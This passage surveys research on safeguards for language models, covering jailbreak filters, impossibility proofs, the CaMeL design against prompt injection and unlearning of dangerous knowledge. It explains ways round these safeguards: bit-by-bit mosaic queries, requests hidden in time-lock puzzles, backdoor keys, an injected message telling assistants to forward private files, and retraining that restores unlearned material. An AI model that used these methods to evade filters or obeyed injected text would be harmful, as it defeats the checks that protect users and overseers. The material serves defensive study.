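A company can recover some of the lost benefit by looking at whole accounts. However, false alarms don't occur at random. A security engineer who looks for vulnerabilities all day will set off the filter repeatedly, much as an attacker would. If false alarms were random, an innocent user would have about a one in eight million chance of setting off the filter three times in three requests, and the company could safely treat a run of alarms as a sign of an attack. Anthropic began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledges that this has a real downside for its customers.

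Better information about users would help more than a wider margin. Breaking into a network is a crime or a routine security test depending on whether the owner agreed, and a classifier often can't determine that from the conversation alone. Anthropic expects to block such work in Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate. Verified access would restore some of the lost usefulness, although a criminal could steal or buy a verified account.

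In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. In June, Anthropic had objected to losing a released model over one narrow jailbreak. The pause is consistent with that objection because it leaves existing models available and doesn't require zero jailbreaks. But by pausing, Anthropic conceded that filters can be too weak for a model's abilities even when nobody has reported a serious jailbreak. Widening an existing filter's safety margin stops more attacks but also blocks more innocent requests, whereas a more accurate filter can reduce both missed attacks and wrongly blocked requests.

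## What can be proved about filters and agent design

Developers want to know how accurate a filter can be and whether anyone can prove that it works. Most proofs so far about filters that judge whether content is harmful are negative. Researchers have proved more in the defender's favour about assistants that have to resist instructions hidden by a third party.

### Judging what an output means

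*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter as a function that leaves any text in the developer's set $P$ of permitted texts unchanged and replaces every other text with a permitted one, such as a refusal. A *syntactic* filter checks only the characters, for instance by searching for a banned word, while a *semantic* filter has to assess the meaning.

Their first result about semantic filters concerns programs, which language models often write. A developer might want to block any program that behaves like ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether it behaves in a given way, unless all programs or none behave that way.

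The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. For any program Q, one can write a new program that runs Q in isolation and then locks the user's files if Q finishes. The new program acts as ransomware exactly when Q finishes. A perfect ransomware detector could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, so no such detector can exist.

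The theorem assumes unlimited memory and programs of any length. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real computers, although checking what a program does is very hard in practice too. The theorem rules out only a filter that catches all ransomware and blocks no harmless code. A filter that refused every program it could not verify would miss no ransomware, but it would block a lot of harmless code.

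Their second result holds for texts of limited length. Encoding a forbidden text doesn't make it harmless if the reader can decode it. So if a text $x$ is forbidden and $g$ is a reversible transformation, $g(x)$ should also be forbidden for any user who can undo $g$. The proof assumes that the model can apply any transformation the user describes, and that the filter has only the output and no information about which transformations the user can undo. For any output $y$, however harmless it looks, some reversible transformation turns a forbidden text into $y$. The filter has to block $y$ because it might be a forbidden text in disguise. A consistent filter must therefore either block everything or permit everything.

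This proof counts some disguises that would be useless to an attacker. Suppose a user decides that "the weather is fine" stands for a particular recipe for nerve gas. If a model then answers "the weather is fine", the user learns nothing, because only someone who already has the recipe could decode it. Encryption with a short key is a more realistic disguise, because the key doesn't contain the recipe. But encrypted text normally looks like gibberish, which a filter could refuse. Glukhov and colleagues also note that the result does not cover a filter that reads the user's instructions along with the answer, as Anthropic's second-generation classifiers do. They did not consider filters that inspect signals inside the model.

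### Forbidden answers from permitted parts

An attacker may be able to assemble forbidden text from permitted answers. Glukhov and colleagues call the requests for those answers *mosaic prompts*. Ransomware, for example, consists largely of functions that ordinary software also needs, such as file encryption. If the user asks for each function in a separate conversation, a filter that checks one conversation at a time never receives the whole program. The forbidden text can be written as $w = S(e_1, \dots, e_n)$, where the $e_i$ are the permitted parts and $S$ is the structure that connects them.

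The user has to know $S$ or be able to get it from the model, which is an obstacle for some attackers. For example, every forbidden text consists of permitted letters, but getting those letters from a model doesn't help someone who doesn't know what order to put them in.

Even a filter that permits only two outputs, say "yes" and "no", can leak any text. Computers store text as ones and zeros, and the user can ask for these digits one at a time, each in a new conversation. This works only if the model can work out the forbidden answer without writing it out and report single digits of it accurately, and if the filter lets the questions through. At eight digits per character, an answer of 1,000 characters takes 8,000 requests. The number of requests doesn't affect the proof, but a company has 8,000 chances to notice the attack. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating harmful outputs as a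 security problem, with measures such as access controls and monitoring of users.

### Requests hidden behind a puzzle

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to study filters that check prompts before they reach the model. They assume that the filter has much less computing power than the model. Otherwise, the developer could replace the model with the filter, and would also have to worry about the filter's own safety. They also assume that the filter lets nearly all innocent prompts through, and that there are a great many possible innocent prompts.

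They also assume that *time-lock puzzles* exist. These are a way of encrypting a message quickly so that opening it takes a fixed, much longer time, even with many computers working in parallel. In the classic version, the sender multiplies two secret primes $p$ and $q$ to get $n$, picks a number $r$ and derives the key from

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n .$$

Someone who knows only $n$, $r$ and $t$ has to start with $r$ and do $t$ squarings in a row, taking the remainder modulo $n$ each time. The sender knows the primes $p$ and $q$ and can first reduce the exponent $2^t$ modulo $(p-1)(q-1)$. For example, with $p=7$, $q=11$, $r=2$ and $t=10$, the ten squarings give 16. The sender divides $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ by 60, gets a remainder of 4 and computes $2^4 = 16$. Even with very large primes and a huge $t$, the sender finishes almost at once.

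The attacker sets $t$ so that the model has time to solve the puzzle and the filter does not. A visible puzzle would look suspicious, so the attacker hides it. The attacker has a simple language model write an innocent-looking prompt, but feeds it the puzzle and the encrypted request in place of the random numbers it would normally use to choose its words. Both look random, so the prompt looks like any other the simple model might write. The target model works backwards from the words to the numbers, solves the puzzle, decrypts the harmful request and answers it. The filter can recover the numbers too, but without solving the puzzle it can't distinguish them from ordinary random ones.

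Ball and colleagues prove that there is a model for which every fast prompt filter fails. They built this model to detect hidden puzzles in its prompts and obey them, and they accept that its behaviour may be contrived. They have not shown that anyone could attack an ordinary model this way, but they point out that seemingly contrived weaknesses have been exploited before. In 2016, for instance, an attacker stole over $60 million on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case.

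A milder form of the problem probably affects ordinary models. If a model understands a code or a rare language that its less powerful filter doesn't, an attacker can write the request in that code or language. A developer can narrow the gap by giving the filter more computing power, or by letting it read the model's internal signals, because the theorem applies only to filters outside the model.

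Ball and colleagues also prove versions of this result for stronger filters. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, no prompt filter that runs in polynomial time can catch their messages, assuming only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. A model that shared a key with an attacker would in effect have a backdoor.

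A filter that reads the answer has more information than one that reads only the prompt. Ball and colleagues prove that it can still fail, even with more computing power than the model, but only where harm is hard to recognise. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. Nerve agent recipes are easier to filter, because a chemist can recognise one. Ball and colleagues measure harm with an imaginary judge that neither the model nor the filter can consult. It has to be unavailable to them because, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains, a judge that anyone could compute would itself be a filter.

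None of these theorems shows how hard it is to get past a filter that a company actually uses. The proofs let the attacker choose any possible input, or let the model cooperate, while a real attacker has to find an input that works before running out of money or losing the account. Even the automated attack that beat Anthropic's classifiers set off a very large number of alarms. A filter can therefore be very useful against attackers with limited budgets, even if a perfect filter is impossible.

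### A certificate for added text

A proof in the defender's favour needs a limit on what the attacker can do. For images, researchers limited the size of the change. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, instead limit how many tokens an attacker may add to a harmful request. (A *token* is the unit of text that a language model processes, usually a word or part of one.)

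Their method, *erase-and-check*, defends against attacks like the one by Zou and colleagues, which adds a string of apparent nonsense to the end of a forbidden request. Erase-and-check deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens. It runs a safety filter on the original and on every shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

The proof is very short. Let $P$ be a harmful request that the filter catches when nobody has tampered with it, and let the attacker add a suffix $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens. One of the shortened versions is missing exactly the tokens of $\alpha$, so it is $P$, and the filter catches it. For a collection $H$ of harmful requests, this gives

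$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim H}\,[\,E(P+\alpha)\,] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{P \sim H}\,[\,F(P)\,] \quad \text{whenever } |\alpha| \le d,$$

where $F(P)$ is 1 if the filter flags $P$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $E$ is the same for erase-and-check.

The certificate turns an average-case test into a worst-case guarantee. The rate at which the filter catches plain harmful requests is a lower bound on the rate at which it catches the same requests with any added suffix of up to $d$ tokens, including suffixes from attack programs that nobody has written yet. Kumar and colleagues certified a rate of 92% on 520 harmful requests with the language model Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 requests with a small classifier trained for the purpose. With $d$ set to 20, the Llama 2 filter still passed about 97% of harmless prompts, and the classifier passed about 98%.

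The cost depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the filter runs 21 times, once on the original and once on each of the 20 shortened versions. If the attacker can scatter tokens through the text, erase-and-check has to try every combination. For a prompt that arrives with 40 tokens, of which up to 3 may be additions, the number of checks is

$$1 + 40 + \binom{40}{2} + \binom{40}{3} = 1 + 40 + 780 + 9{,}880 = 10{,}701.$$

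If those 3 tokens had to sit together in one block, 118 checks would be enough. If up to 20 of the 40 tokens could be scattered additions, it would take about 619 billion checks. With the small classifier on one graphics processor, the average time per prompt rose from 0.32 seconds for two scattered tokens to 28 seconds for six.

More checks also create more chances for a false alarm. If each check wrongly flagged a harmless text 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, 21 checks would block about 2% of harmless prompts and 10,701 checks would block practically all. With six scattered tokens, however, the small classifier still passed 99% of harmless prompts. Its training had included shortened versions of harmless prompts, and its errors on such similar texts are unlikely to be independent.

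The certificate does not cover rephrasing. It works because deleting the attacker's tokens restores a request the filter is known to catch. If the attacker translates the request, turns it into a scene from a novel or splits it into innocent-looking questions, no deletion restores the original. The filter may still catch the new wording, but the proof does not guarantee it. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself for future work. An attacker who only adds text can also escape the guarantee by adding $d+1$ tokens, and many jailbreaks add whole paragraphs. Gilmer and colleagues' complaint about small changes to images applies here too, because real attackers have no reason to stay within the limit.

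Kumar and colleagues also tried faster versions without a certificate. One checked 30% of the shortened texts and caught more than 90% of the attacked prompts. However, the attack targeted the underlying classifier, not the whole procedure, so the test was not adaptive.

### Prompt injection as a design problem

Defenders have a better starting point against prompt injection. Willison, who named it, attributes it to the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. Detectors for injected instructions have mostly failed against adaptive attackers, but the designer of an assistant can arrange the software so that a fooled model can't do much damage.

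In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. A *privileged* model sees the user's request and plans which tools to use, such as one that sends email, but never reads untrusted text. A *quarantined* model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds a record of where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the user essentially asks the system to find Bob's address in the team's messages and tell him the meeting is at 3 p.m. CaMeL would handle this request as follows.

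1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the messages, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address and sends the note there. No model has read the messages yet.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the messages.
3. The quarantined model reads them and returns an address. The interpreter stores it with labels that record its source and who may read it.
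4. Before the note goes out, the interpreter applies a security policy to the labels and either allows the action or blocks it.

Suppose an attacker posts a message that tells assistants to forward the user's private files. The message may completely fool the quarantined model, but that model can only return a wrong value for Bob's address. The program contains no step that forwards files, and the message can't add one. This property, called *control-flow integrity*, means that only the plan made from the user's request determines which actions can happen and in what order.

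The attacker can still tamper with the data. If the quarantined model returns the attacker's address as Bob's, the note will go to the attacker unless a policy stops it. An ordinary sandbox, which restricts the programs and connections an assistant may use, wouldn't help. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox permits email, an injected prompt can still make the assistant send sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL's policies can allow one email and block another because they check where the contents of each came from.

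### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

The *AgentDojo* benchmark has 97 tasks, such as managing email or making travel bookings, and 629 security test cases. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports running CaMeL on all of them through an adapter. None of the attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when nobody was attacking, while SecureClaw completed 59.

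Blocking every attack in a fixed set would be weak evidence of security by itself, as it is on jailbreak benchmarks. CaMeL's structure is stronger evidence, because the interpreter enforces the plan whatever words the attacker chooses.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured how much the policies reduce task completion. They ran CaMeL with two language models on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With the policies off and no attack, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with one model and 71% with the other. A few attacks succeeded with the policies off. With the policies on, no attack succeeded in any completed run, but CaMeL completed only 37.5% of the tasks with either model.

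Much of the protection came from planning before reading. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs an action that the program for the user's task would never contain, so the plan should stop it without any policy. But two of these attacks succeeded with the policies off. In both cases the user had asked the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the privileged model wrote a program that carried out whatever the file contained.

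Requests like that one explain much of the loss in usefulness. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) call a task *data-dependent* if the right actions depend on what the assistant reads. For example, an assistant asked to complete today's items on a to-do list can't plan its actions until it has read the list. Their Microsoft system, FIDES, plans one step at a time. It hides untrusted data from the planner and lets a quarantined model pass back only answers in a fixed format. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o1 model, it also completed 16% more tasks than a basic planner under policy enforcement.

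Labels only protect data if the software applies them everywhere, and Garby and colleagues found two gaps in CaMeL. In the first, a program clears a flag unless a customer's balance is above some amount. CaMeL updates labels only when a line runs, so if the balance is high and the program skips that line, the flag stays marked as public although it now reveals something about the balance. The program can then use the flag to decide whether to email an outsider. The second gap is a retry loop outside the labelled part of the system. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time. An outside attacker would have trouble getting such programs written, since the privileged model doesn't read the attacker's text, but the gaps show why a design like this needs a proof.

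Garby and colleagues therefore built a small programming language for assistants and proved a *noninterference* theorem for it, checking the proof by computer. Roughly, untrusted data cannot influence anything the program treats as trusted, and secret data cannot influence anything public, except where the program explicitly allows it. An assistant written in this language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. Both failures were on a task in which the user asked the assistant to pay a bill from a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Once the user has told the assistant to trust the file, labels can't be used to tell a real bill from a fake one. CaMeL's original evaluation included the same kind of failure, which its developers place outside their threat model.

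### Later designs and a weaker goal

Other successors from 2026 check more of the plan or extend the design to new settings. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the whole program before it starts. In a company's security centre, for example, it can reject a plan that disconnects a computer from the network without first getting approval. CaMeL alone would detect the problem only when it reached that step.

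*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes a program with branches for everything that might appear, such as a cookie notice. On a benchmark of computer tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker still can't add actions, but can steer the program into the wrong branch, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice. Policies do little to prevent this, because the same click command could close a window or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer.

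Full noninterference also forbids some things that users want. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives the example of an assistant that replies to anyone's meeting request with the user's free times. Noninterference rules this out because a stranger's email causes the assistant to reveal private data. Dongol instead compares the assistant with an imaginary *reference agent* that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys injected text. The assistant is *relatively secure* if an attacker who can tell two secrets apart with an injection could also tell them apart by sending some input to the reference agent. By this definition, an injection that obtains a password reset code is a leak, but one that obtains the user's free times isn't, because a genuine meeting request would have obtained them too.

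Dongol proves that an assistant is relatively secure if, as soon as it first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool that an injection could use. The proof, also checked by computer, covers every plan and a very wide range of model behaviour, much as a cryptographic definition covers every efficient adversary. It assumes that each injection triggers a single action, that when the model obeys an injection doesn't depend on the user's secrets, and that the attacker sees the content and order of the assistant's messages but not their exact timing. It covers only leaks, so it doesn't rule out an injection that deletes files without revealing anything.

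A definition of security can also be too easy to meet. Dongol notes that an assistant that isn't allowed to do anything is relatively secure, so developers have to test separately whether it still completes its tasks. An assistant that loses its email tool after reading a message can summarise the message safely but can't reply to it.

### Why these designs do not stop jailbreaks

All these designs depend on knowing whose instructions to trust. Costa and colleagues state that their threat model treats the user's request as trusted, as do Nikolaou and colleagues. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of cooperating assistants, likewise separates instructions given directly by the user from instructions that arrive in outside data, and defends against the second kind. The user's intent determines which actions are permitted, and the software can enforce that limit without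 judging whether any text is harmful.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. If someone asks CaMeL how to make a nerve agent, the request is trusted by definition, and the plan is to answer it. The answer may involve no outside data or tools, so the labels and policies have nothing to block. Dongol's reference agent would carry out the same request, so the answer wouldn't count as a leak either. The developer would have to decide whether the answer is harmful, and filters can't make that judgement perfectly.

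Access controls can still restrain a malicious user when the harm requires a tool or someone else's data. A bank can give its assistant access only to the account of the customer who has logged in, and then no prompt will make it show another customer's balance. Access controls don't help when the dangerous information is in the model's weights.

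## Removing knowledge from a model

A developer who can't block every harmful request can try to remove the dangerous information from the model's weights, so that a jailbreak can't extract it. Researchers call this unlearning, but use the word for three different goals.

One goal is to erase the influence of particular training records. For example, a patient might want a hospital's model to be the same as if it had never been trained on her file. Another is to erase knowledge of a subject, such as how to make a virus spread more easily, wherever the model learned it. A more modest goal is to stop a model from revealing something that its weights may still contain.

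In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) propose using "untraining" for erasing records and keeping "unlearning" for erasing a subject. In their example, a model learns to recognise shapes from many circles and a few stars, and someone wants two circles and one star removed. A model retrained without them will still recognise the missing circles, because many others remain, but it may fail on the missing star. To erase the subject of circles, the developer would have to make the model fail on all circles.

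Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish between removing information from a model and suppressing its output. They report that most unlearning methods for generative AI only suppress output, so they resemble alignment training more than unlearning.

### The definition from privacy research

Unlearning research began with personal records, largely because European law gives people a right to demand that companies delete them. Retraining a large model without the records is extremely expensive, so most methods adjust the existing weights instead. These methods are usually considered successful if nobody can tell the adjusted model from a retrained one.

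Let $D$ be the training data, $S$ the records to delete and $A(D)$ the model that training produces. Training involves random choices, so $A(D)$ can come out differently each time. Let $U$ be the model after unlearning. The method is *$(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning* if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U \in R] + \delta$$

and

$$\Pr[U \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta .$$

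If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0, unlearning and retraining produce exactly the same distribution of models. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0, any property of the weights is at most about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other. The definition is adapted from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change what a model reveals.

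This is a worst-case definition, much like the one for ciphers. Suppose an attacker receives either the unlearned model or a retrained one and has to guess which it is. The attacker's advantage is at most $e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + \delta$, or about 0.11 in the example. This limit holds even if the attacker has all the weights and unlimited computing power, and trains the model further before guessing.

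Under the definition, an unlearned model should still answer a question about the deleted records if a model retrained without them could answer it by generalising from other data. It is hard to measure whether unlearning succeeded, because a tester has to compare two distributions of models, and training even one large model for comparison costs as much as the company was trying to save by not retraining.

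Exact unlearning avoids the measurement problem by retraining part of the system without the deleted record. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes a method in which a company divides its data into shards, with each record in only one shard, and trains a separate model on each. The company combines the models' outputs by vote to produce each answer. When someone requests a deletion, it retrains only the model whose shard contained the record. It can save more work by training on each shard in slices and storing a copy of the model before adding each new slice. Retraining can then start from the last copy trained without the record.

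If eight requests arrive together and fall at random among 20 shards, they affect about seven shards on average, so the company has to repeat about a third of the training, or less with slices. Bourtoule and colleagues measured a speed-up of 4.6 times for eight requests on a simple dataset of purchases, with a loss of less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the speed-up for 39 requests was only 1.36 times, and one measure of accuracy fell by 19 points because models trained on small shards were weak. Starting from models already trained on other pictures reduced the loss of accuracy to about 2 points. Bogen and colleagues add that a developer can't apply the method to a language model it has already trained without shards.

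Even exact unlearning depends on an assumption about the people who request deletions. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) finds that the shard method's guarantee holds only if people choose their deletions without reacting to the models. Someone who has studied the models could choose deletions that depend on how the company happened to divide the data. The paper modifies the method to restore a guarantee against such people.

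A company may also want to unlearn without keeping all its training data. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves that a method using only the model and the records to delete cannot, in general, achieve a small $\varepsilon$ and still leave a useful model. As a toy example, suppose the model is just the median of the data. The datasets {0, 5, 9} and {3, 5, 9} both give 5. After someone deletes the 5, retraining gives 4.5 for the first dataset and 6 for the second. A method that uses only the old model and the deleted number has the same inputs in both cases, so it can't match retraining on both.

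### Why the definition does not fit dangerous subjects

The formal definition of unlearning starts from a list of records, and nobody can write a complete list for "knowledge of bioweapons". Triantafillou and colleagues sketch a definition for unlearning a subject, in which the unlearned model must be indistinguishable from one that never trained on any example of that subject. They acknowledge that a developer may be unable to identify all of those examples.

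Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman to show why removing knowledge from a model is difficult. If a developer removes every copyrighted picture of him from the training data, photographs of people in Spiderman costumes will remain. Also removing comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would probably work, but it would take out a great deal that has nothing to do with Spiderman. A real image generator, CommonCanvas, was trained without copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, yet it can still draw him because he appeared in personal photographs in its training data.

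Dangerous biology also has no clear boundary. A paper on how a virus enters human cells is useful to both vaccine designers and attackers. If a developer removes only papers about weapons, the model may infer some of the missing material from general virology, but removing all virology would make it much less useful to doctors.

### Testing with multiple-choice questions

Without a usable definition, researchers mostly test for dangerous knowledge by asking the model questions. The standard test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes it as 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. A good unlearning method should bring a model's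 WMDP score close to 25% without lowering its score on MMLU, a general test that covers 57 subjects.

Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method called RMU, which works as follows.

1. The developer collects a *forget set* of texts about the dangerous subject and a *retain set* of ordinary texts.
2. The model reads a text from the forget set. Training pushes its activations, the numbers it computes partway through, towards a fixed random vector.
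3. The model reads a text from the retain set. Training keeps its activations close to those of the original model.
4. The developer repeats this until the model does badly on the dangerous subject and nearly as well as before on everything else.

In symbols, training minimises

$$\|h(x_f) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\|h(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\|^2,$$

where $x_f$ and $x_r$ are texts from the forget and retain sets, $h$ and $h_0$ are the activations of the new and original models, $u$ is the random vector and $c$ sets its length. A larger $\alpha$ protects ordinary knowledge better but makes the unlearning weaker.

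RMU does very well on the behavioural test. On Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, it reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, while the MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) reported these figures in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, and then tried to recover the lost knowledge.

The WMDP questions are an imperfect measure of a model's knowledge even without an attacker. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. They therefore also used a subset of 868 questions, leaving out those that three other models could answer from the options alone.

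Researchers still judge unlearning by a model's answers to test questions. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) evaluated a new unlearning method by the model's accuracy on WMDP and MMLU. *K-Bench* (2026) points out that weight-changing methods rest on the assumption that such answers are enough to show what a model still knows.

### Attackers who have the weights

Łucki and colleagues judge unlearning for safety by the worst case, counting it as a failure if anyone can recover significant accuracy without teaching the model the dangerous material again. They gave their attacker the weights and tested two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, and ordinary refusal training on the same subjects. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, on which the unprotected model scored 64.4%.

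| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from the model's middle layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Retraining on five texts from the forget set | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Cancelling the change that unlearning made to the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Adding an optimised text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
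| Deleting the weights most responsible for the unlearning | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

Only the retraining could teach the model anything, so Łucki and colleagues also retrained the models on just ten texts from the retain set, which by design contains none of the dangerous material. Accuracy rose to 61.6% for RMU, 57.0% for refusal training and 52.7% for NPO. With 1,000 such texts, accuracy recovered completely for all three. Ten harmless texts can't teach a model hundreds of facts about dangerous viruses, so the facts must have stayed in the weights.

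The strongest attack on RMU recovered all the knowledge it was meant to remove, although a developer who looked only at the middle layers would have thought RMU much safer than refusal training. NPO resisted the attacks better, but the NPO model scored 6 points lower on MMLU than the unprotected model. The optimised text was an adaptive attack. A standard automated search had failed against RMU in earlier tests, but Łucki and colleagues succeeded after adapting the search to how RMU works.

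The reported figures may overstate how useful some of these attacks would be to a criminal. RMU makes a model produce gibberish when it detects a dangerous subject. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs explanations, but some of the best attack texts made the model choose the right multiple-choice answers without restoring its ability to hold a conversation.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tried to distinguish knowledge that unlearning had only hidden from knowledge that retraining had newly taught. They collected facts that give no clues about one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and applied unlearning to all of them. The attacker then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Learning when the World Health Organization began can't teach a model the year of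 an unrelated battle, so if the model answers questions about the remaining facts correctly more often than chance, the answers were probably still in its weights.

They tested three methods, mainly on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, with 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. They measured success by the *recovery rate*,

$$\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}} .$$

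For facts that the model had learned in pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method that kept the model useful. This somewhat overstates the attacker's success, because guessing alone scores 25%. If the original model scored 64%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 56%, which keeps roughly four-fifths of the original's lead over guessing.

Deeb and Roger got a different result with invented facts. They taught the model random birthdays by fine-tuning and then tried to remove them. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. Researchers sometimes test unlearning on facts they have just taught the model, so they may overestimate how well it would work on knowledge from pre-training.

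A high recovery rate shows that information remained in the weights, but information may also remain when the rate is low. Deeb and Roger note that an unlearning method could hide each fact in a separate part of the network, so retraining on some facts might not uncover the others.

### Safeguards built to resist retraining

Some developers have tried to make retraining harder. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presents a method, TAR, that first scrambles the model's activations on dangerous texts, much as RMU does. It then simulates attackers who retrain the model, and adjusts the weights so that the retraining fails. The paper reports success against most of the 28 attacks tested and calls TAR the first method to withstand its tests.

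In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated three of those attacks with the original software and settings. The developers had reported that two failed completely and one recovered only about 45% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random choices, such as the order of the training examples. The best run of each attack exceeded 60% accuracy, close to the model's accuracy before unlearning.

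The developers had not misreported anything, since their figures were within the range of the new runs. But attackers can repeat an attack and keep the best result.

Qi and colleagues also found out why some retraining runs failed. TAR caused a huge jump in the model's error during the first steps, which could damage the model before it relearned anything. An attacker who started with smaller updates avoided the jump and reliably recovered the knowledge within 1,000 steps. With an early version of TAR, some of the knowledge could be recovered without retraining. The model scored about 25% in the usual test format, but over 45% when the testers put the same questions in its normal chat format. The next version fixed this but made the model oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

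A second defence, RepNoise, had a similar problem. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after an attacker retrained it on 10,000 examples, but their software always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times, the worst run at two of the three training speeds left the model about as harmful as an unprotected one.

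Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may still make attacks harder, but recommend narrower claims about them. They compare these claims to ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover an hour-long attack or the use of explosives. A developer could similarly state how much data, computing power and skill a safeguard can withstand.

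Which tools an attacker may use matters as much as how much time they have. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that tests of open-weight safeguards have concentrated too much on retraining, since people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources. A safeguard could therefore withstand thousands of retraining steps and still fail against an attacker who leaves the weights unchanged.

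### Filtering the training data

Knowledge that a model never acquired is harder to recover. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text about dangerous biology. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the pre-training data. In the last phase of training, the weaker version used a classifier to check the flagged documents and keep those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

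This comes close to meeting Triantafillou and colleagues' definition, because the developer trains without examples of the subject. A keyword list can't identify those examples exactly, so O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little.

An attacker then retrained the models on texts about dangerous biology. The filtered models were still resistant after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas existing safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on dangerous texts, but it didn't bring back any dangerous knowledge in the filtered models.

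O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which an attacker could probably rent for around $100, and running it longer would cost little more. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle. Their attacker used a ready-made collection of 24,453 documents from the WMDP project, whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. An attacker without such a collection would have to assemble one, and would need expertise to choose the right documents.

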